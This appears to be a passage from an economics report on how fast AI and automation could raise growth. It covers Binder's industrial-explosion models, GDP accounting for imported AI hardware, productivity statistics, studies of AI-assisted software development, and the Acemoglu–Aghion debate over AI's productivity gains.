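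China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its peak. According to a forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at the height of its boom, and China's electricity output grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. Explosive growth would have to be at least twice as fast as these booms. But those countries relied on human builders and could not double their number in a few years.

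Economists use adjustment costs to represent the difficulty of building quickly. These costs make each new machine more expensive the faster the capital stock expands, so they slow a fast economy much more than a slow one. Suppose that expanding capital by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the price of the machines, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more. In the earlier example, reinvesting everything would then give growth of about 26% instead of 35%. If capital were worth only one year of output, growth would fall from 95% to about 57%.

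GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, includes adjustment costs and lets investors choose how much to spend on chips and other capital. Growth in the model can still rise far above today's rate. But the model also puts the best amount to invest in AI today at $25 trillion, a dubious figure that suggests adjustment costs are only part of what holds real investors back.

### How quickly could machines copy themselves?

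These models combine every kind of capital into one quantity, so they can't show whether an economy makes enough steel to build its machine tools. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addressed this in a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The first, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, uses US government data on what 398 sectors buy from one another and how much equipment they need.

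In an economy with only one sector, the fastest possible growth rate would be:

g = (1 − a − d)/b

Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials (a) and requires 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment (d). The remaining 40 cents can buy new equipment. If it takes 60 cents of equipment (b) to produce a dollar of output a year, output can grow by 40/60, or 67%, a year. With 398 sectors, a, d and b become large tables, and a computer finds the mix of sectors that grows fastest if people reinvest all the output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method.

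With free labour and factories running as they do today, Binder's economy doubles in 1.1 years. Machinery makes up 17% of its output, compared with 1% in today's economy, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5%. It grows much faster than the 35% in the earlier example mainly because it doesn't build homes or shops, which tie up a lot of capital and produce no machines.

Binder then adds the costs that a real economy would face. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times:

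| Assumption, added to those above it | Factories run as today | Factories run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter use, buildings 6 months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

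The price of robots has little effect on growth because they pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that works almost all the time replaces about $260,000 of labour a year at $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much compute, the round-the-clock economy would still double in 1.5 years, before allowing for mining costs, delays and consumption.

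Metals hardly slow growth either. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. The ore would be poorer, with about 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%, so miners would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper, close to the level below which extraction takes at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and iron, which matters far more to this economy, is plentiful.

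Oil is a more serious problem, because building an economy five times as large would take at least 2.5 trillion barrels and only about 1.5 trillion remain. Binder therefore calculates growth without fossil fuels as well. At the costs expected for 2030, a round-the-clock economy doubles in 1.4 years if it runs on nuclear power and 1.5 years if it runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels.

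These results imply considerably slower growth than the third row of the table, which is supposed to allow for the switch to renewable power. Even the solar figure is too fast, because it assumes four hours of storage, which won't last a night. Binder agreed when a reader pointed this out. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would probably take closer to two years than one to double, even if people consumed nothing.

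### Delays and saving

Construction delays do more damage in a fast-growing economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder uses a simple model in which all output becomes new capital after a delay of τ years:

g = r · e^(−gτ)

Here r is the growth rate without the delay. If r is 0.8 and the delay is half a year, g is 0.59. If the delay is two years, g is 0.38, and doubling r to 1.6 raises g only to 0.54. Once construction takes longer than the economy takes to double, better machines raise growth much less than faster construction does.

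Consumption has the largest effect of all. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save:

growth rate = (G − ρ)/η

G is the growth rate if people reinvest everything. ρ measures how much they prefer consumption now to consumption later, partly because a catastrophe could prevent the later consumption. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a ρ of 10% and an η of 1.5. With these values, people in the round-the-clock economy reinvest a little over half of output, and output grows by about 38% a year. If factories run only as much as they do today, growth is 26% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

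Part 3 also considers faster production methods. Companies without human staff could do without offices, and cheap robots could let them return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might suit such an economy better than a modern mill with five. Binder estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months, though he considers several of the gains uncertain. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology, whereas the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

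### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can't switch to this kind of growth at once, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how fast today's American economy could make the transition without anyone's consumption falling. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mostly electricity, because every sector needs utilities and they are the slowest of the important sectors to expand.

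If new capital worked immediately and factories ran round the clock, electricity output would double in 2.4 years. With realistic construction delays, it would take about four years. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and houses contain little that a factory needs.

If people reinvest half of output and new capital takes half a year to enter use, electricity doubles in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling, only a little faster than China managed from 2004 to 2007, and 35% during the second. Even after full automation, the economy might take four years to reach explosive growth. If people reinvest 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years, or about 11% growth a year. American private investment is now well below 30% of output,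 and over a quarter of it doesn't go into physical capital.

Early growth depends little on how much people invest at the start. In a simpler version of the model, investors put part of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output a year, and still doubles in about twelve if they invest 0.1%, because the automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

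### What the calculation leaves out

Binder assumes that engineers have already developed AI and robots able to do the work. His economy needs no further research, but his calculation doesn't estimate how long the initial development would take. One forum user, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, seems right to conclude that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely one is.

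The $30,000 price also depends on mass production, since humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is a fairly minor worry, because Binder tested costs ten times as high. The amount of compute needed is less certain. Estimates of what it takes to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so the true figure could be a hundred times his central one, well beyond the range he tested. Responding to a reader about bottlenecks, Binder acknowledged that very inefficient AI could slow growth considerably, but he expected the cost of running it to keep falling.

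Shortages of particular products are harder to rule out because the model of the transition has only 71 sectors. It can't show a shortage of transformers, for example, if electrical equipment makers have enough capacity in total. When readers asked about advanced chips, Binder said he had not yet investigated them in detail.

His construction times are also optimistic. They leave out the time customers spend waiting in a queue, and when orders are backed up, getting a transformer takes much longer than building one. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy growing steadily, but during the transition every company would want the same equipment at once, and queues would be longest. His fastest scenarios also leave out all the time regulators take, although permits and grid connections delay many data centres today.

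The modelled transition also assumes a planner who directs every investment and never overbuilds. Real investors would sometimes build too much and then stop, as they did with railways and fibre-optic cables. Each such bust could set back an automated economy more than it would ours, because a year without investment would mean losing most of a doubling.

Binder defends his assumptions about saving in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have no workers to run them. Under full automation, after two years a country that reinvested all its output would produce twice as much as one that reinvested half, so governments that feared their rivals would want to save. This explains why saving might rise, but voters who have lost their jobs may well demand a larger share of output straight away.

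Some readers asked who would buy all these goods. Most of the output would be machines for making more machines, and Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every one to two years, the economy would reach that level within about three and a half to seven years of completing its transition. After that, growth would depend on whether people wanted much larger projects, such as an arms race or settlements in space.

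Binder argues that even if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the remaining one. As in the weak-link calculations, this assumes that they can learn the remaining jobs. He adds that explosive growth requires machines to take over only mining, construction, manufacturing and similar work, and doesn't depend on whether they can replace doctors or babysitters.

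That is because he forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. This matters when comparing his results with other forecasts, because Baumol's cost disease could keep measured economic growth far below 30% a year even while industry was expanding faster than ever before.

### Machines that learn each job from data

Full automation may also take a long time because AI needs data about each kind of work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which companies produce this data by recording how they do each task. The records make machines better at the task, and machines take it over once they can do it more cheaply than people.

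If the amount of capital is fixed, automation can start quickly but eventually slows. The share of tasks that people do follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, the share might halve between year 5 and year 20, then take until year 80 to halve again. People keep the last tasks because machines, even if they can do them, remain too inefficient to be worth using.

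The result changes when people can also invest in more machines. Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth then becomes explosive within a finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and each extra piece of data helps much less than the last. More machines produce more output and more data, the data makes all the machines more productive, and better machines take over further tasks. Unlike machines, data in this model never wears out.

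Contrary to the usual lesson about weak links, automation in this model benefits when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The economy then has to keep doing the tasks that machines are bad at, and so keeps collecting data about them. If tasks are easy to substitute, companies may concentrate on those for which they already have plenty of data and leave the rest to people permanently.

The proof shows that this would happen in a finite time, which could be ten years or several centuries. The timing depends heavily on whether data from one kind of work helps with others. Farboodi and colleagues describe a case in which machines quickly take over a core of closely related tasks, but people keep doing most other work because data from the core tasks is of little use for it. If robots can learn little about wiring a house from records of office work, the economy could stay in that state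 for a long time before the explosive phase began.

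## What output, productivity and adoption data show so far

AI can raise output through spending on data centres and by helping the people who use it get more done. American statistics already show the effect of the spending, though it is smaller than it looks because so much of the hardware is imported. Forecasts of rapid growth depend on the gains from using AI, which so far are too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity.

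### Why imported chips add little to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people, companies and governments buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other items include goods made abroad. ColoradoBiz quotes an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If an American shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, GDP rises by roughly the $500 difference.

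If a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and spends $6 billion of that on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion and GDP rises by $4 billion. The imported servers neither add to GDP nor reduce it when they arrive, but they may add a lot later if people use them to produce something valuable.

### What the building boom adds to growth

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to choose which kinds of spending to count. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, count software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Apart from a small correction for compounding, they calculate each item's contribution to annualised growth as:

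contribution = share of GDP × growth in the quarter × 4

If computers made up 1% of GDP and spending on them grew by 10% in a quarter after inflation, they would add 0.4 percentage points to annualised GDP growth. Soto and colleagues then subtract only a portion of net imports of computers and parts, because some imported computers go to households and don't count as investment.

Fed economists estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. Axios also reports that AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports in 2025.

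The contribution may have been close to zero in the third quarter. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted about as much as investment in computers and software added. His calculation leaves out data-centre buildings and power plants, which American workers build, so the Fed economists' method would probably give a higher figure.

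Published estimates disagree in large part because they treat imports differently. The table includes figures from Jason Furman of Harvard and Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, both reported by Gizmodo, and from Knightley, an economist at the bank ING.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | No | 92% of growth |
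| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centres and power | Partly | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | All information processing, software and data centres | No | 50% of growth |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | About zero |

The best current estimate is therefore between zero and 0.75 points, depending on the quarter. Imports will probably stay high. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) points out that companies have to keep buying new generations of equipment to benefit from its rapid improvement.

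Spending adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $725 billion on data centres every year, this would add nothing to growth after the first year, and a cut would reduce growth. None of these estimates shows how large the economy would be without AI, because some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects.

### Output and productivity growth

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending.

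Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, which brought the four-quarter average to about 2.2%, close to the normal rate. One strong quarter is therefore not enough to show that growth has accelerated.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether AI helps people produce more. In American businesses outside farming, it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. These figures predate the upward revision to GDP. Because these businesses produce about three quarters of GDP, the revision could raise the 2.1% figure to around 2.4%.

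An extra 0.7 points a year is a substantial improvement, but its timing does not match AI's progress and adoption well. Productivity rose 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Growth was faster in 2024, when AI was less capable and fewer firms used it, than it has been since.

AI could still have raised productivity by too little to stand out from year-to-year changes in growth. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. If each of them saved 4% of their working time and turned all of it into extra output, productivity would be about 1.5% higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, that is half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth changed by almost twice that between 2024 and 2025.

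Economists can look for a clearer signal by comparing industries. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality. But these trends have been fairly steady over time, so the difference probably has causes other than AI. A widening gap would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity.

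Even a large gain could be hard to measure. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts at half the price, its revenue stays the same, and the gain appears in the data only if statisticians record the fall in price. Sales of AI to other firms can overstate the gain. When a bank pays $1 million for AI services, the AI company's sales rise by $1 million, but GDP does not rise unless the bank produces more.

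Soto and colleagues conclude that AI's gains on individual tasks do not yet seem to have led to faster economic growth overall. They give no number for AI's effect on productivity.

### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to see where those gains go, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each step of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They tracked each developer's weekly output before adopting an AI tool and for up to 30 weeks afterwards, and compared it with the output of a similar developer exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving any trace.

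Developers who adopted tools that complete lines of code made about 40% more commits (saved sets of code changes). The increase was 140% when they also used agents that write code under supervision, and 180% when they added agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work.

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
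| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. The elasticity of substitution that best fits the data is 0.25. At that value, if both inputs matter equally at a stage, unlimited output from the previous stage would raise its own output by only 26%.

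Users have benefited even less. More new apps are appearing in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but ratings and downloads suggest that people do not spend more time on new apps in total. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

The study is limited to public projects, and its figure for releases comes from the minority of developers who had already released software. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just before a busy period, although the same method gave very small effects for two tools that do not use AI. Thirty weeks may also be too short for a large new project to reach its first release, so some of the missing releases may only be late.

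Jones and Tonetti estimate that software accounts for about 2% of American output. A 30% gain in finished software would therefore raise total output by roughly 0.6%, or 0.15 percentage points a year over four years. This assumes that every developer gains as much as those in the study.

### A company that tried to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company for more than two years. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The researchers therefore regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

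A study of one company covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The main analysis was limited to the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted AI. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI increased pull requests 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically reliable. The researchers think these methods understate the effect because they attribute much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes over time, although AI use was rising throughout the company.

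The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it increased with experience. In a month-by-month analysis, developers submitted about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months and twice as many after nine. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose about 20-fold over nine months to $856 per developer per month.

Review then became the bottleneck, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The company responded by giving AI more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not reverse changes more often, which is encouraging, but this measure misses many faults and does not show whether customers wanted the new features.

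### How many firms use AI

Only a minority of American firms report using AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used it in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18%, almost entirely because of the new wording. The share answering yes to the new question then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031.

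The survey counts each firm once, whatever its size. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than 22%. But many firms that say they use AI use it very little.

The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. AI's benefits could still be growing without raising this share. The firms that already benefited may be benefiting more, and if all the firms in an industry cut their costs with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

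### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

Important technologies have been slow to produce gains before. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. Power stations began supplying customers in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and did not provide half until around 1920.

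In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built several storeys to keep the machines close to the shafts. Many of the first owners to adopt electricity replaced only the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build cheaper single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But they had little reason to abandon a steam-powered factory that still made money, so many waited until it wore out. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

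At the software company, AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. New code may suit AI better, just as new factories suited electric motors, although the newer collections also use more modern programming languages.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official figures can understate productivity while firms reorganise around a new technology. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10% because the accounts do not record the value of the reorganisation. If the firm then produces $11 million with all 100 workers, measured productivity rises by 22%, although the firm is only 10% more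 productive than it was at the start.

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that, counting unrecorded investment related to computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures indicated.

Unrecorded investment could plausibly be hiding a few tenths of a point of AI's current effect on annual US growth, but it seems unlikely to be hiding a boom. Such investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing as a share of output. To hide one point of growth every year, American firms would have to increase it by about $320 billion each year, which is equivalent to taking another four million workers, paid $80,000 each, off their normal work every year.

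### Delay or a permanent bottleneck?

Large gains in writing code and small gains in finished software today would be expected if firms are slow to reorganise, or if some essential human task can never become faster. If slow reorganisation is the cause, firms will eventually get the benefit of AI. If the human task is the cause, output will stay limited however long they wait.

Following the same firms for longer would help distinguish a delay from a permanent bottleneck. If the problem is delay, firms that adopted AI early should keep pulling ahead of later adopters, even when both use the same models, and new firms, with no old systems to replace, should do better than established ones. If the bottleneck is permanent, finished output should level off while the amount of code keeps growing.

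Pay and employment data would also help show whether human work is a permanent bottleneck. If reviewing code remains a bottleneck, reviewers should become more numerous or better paid relative to programmers. If the same happened across the economy, workers' share of income should rise as human work became the scarce input. Instead, it has been falling. Labour's share of American business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The decline started long before generative AI, so we can learn little from it about AI's effect so far, but a lasting reversal would support the idea of a permanent bottleneck.

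The evidence from programming slightly favours the view that the limits on AI's effects are delays rather than permanent. At the software company, gains grew with experience, and managers automated much of the code review within a year of it becoming a bottleneck. However, deciding what customers want may be much harder to automate than checking code, and Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the use of new apps. A delay can also matter as much as a permanent limit for a particular forecast. If AI took as long as electricity did, it would not transform most firms before the 2060s.

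### Acemoglu's forecast of small gains

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied four numbers:

gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

He estimated that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of the economy, and that using it would pay for 23% of them within ten years. AI would reduce labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average from two experiments with writers and customer-service staff. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks:

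0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the estimated gain to 0.53%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth* (2024). Using Acemoglu's formula with estimates from a wider range of studies, they found that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.07 to 1.24 points every year, with a median of 0.68. A second method, which assumed that AI would resemble electricity or earlier digital technology, gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Their median is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, although it comes from the same formula, because moderately higher inputs multiply:

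| Inputs (each change added to the one above) | Gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| AI pays for 50% of exposed tasks | 1.4% | 0.14 points |
| AI can affect 40% of the economy | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| AI saves 50% of labour costs | 5.4% | 0.5 points |

Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's first two inputs are low. His figure for exposed tasks came from judgements in 2023 about what language models and software built on them could do, before agents could work alone for hours. His figure for the share of those tasks worth automating came from a study of computer vision, which often needs a costly custom system for each use. A firm can now apply one general model to many kinds of work.

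His assumed saving of 27% has held up better. A 30% increase in releases with the same amount of work cuts the labour cost of each release by 23%, which is close to his assumption. The saving looks much larger if output is measured by commits, which rose 180%. It is uncertain whether programmers' gains will extend to other occupations.

Acemoglu's formula leaves out faster research, so growth could exceed every figure in the table if AI made research much more productive. Productivity data cannot yet settle the dispute, because Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's median differ by about 0.6 percentage points a year, less than the change in American productivity growth between 2024 and 2025. After ten years, the difference would be more than 6% of output, which would be much easier to see.
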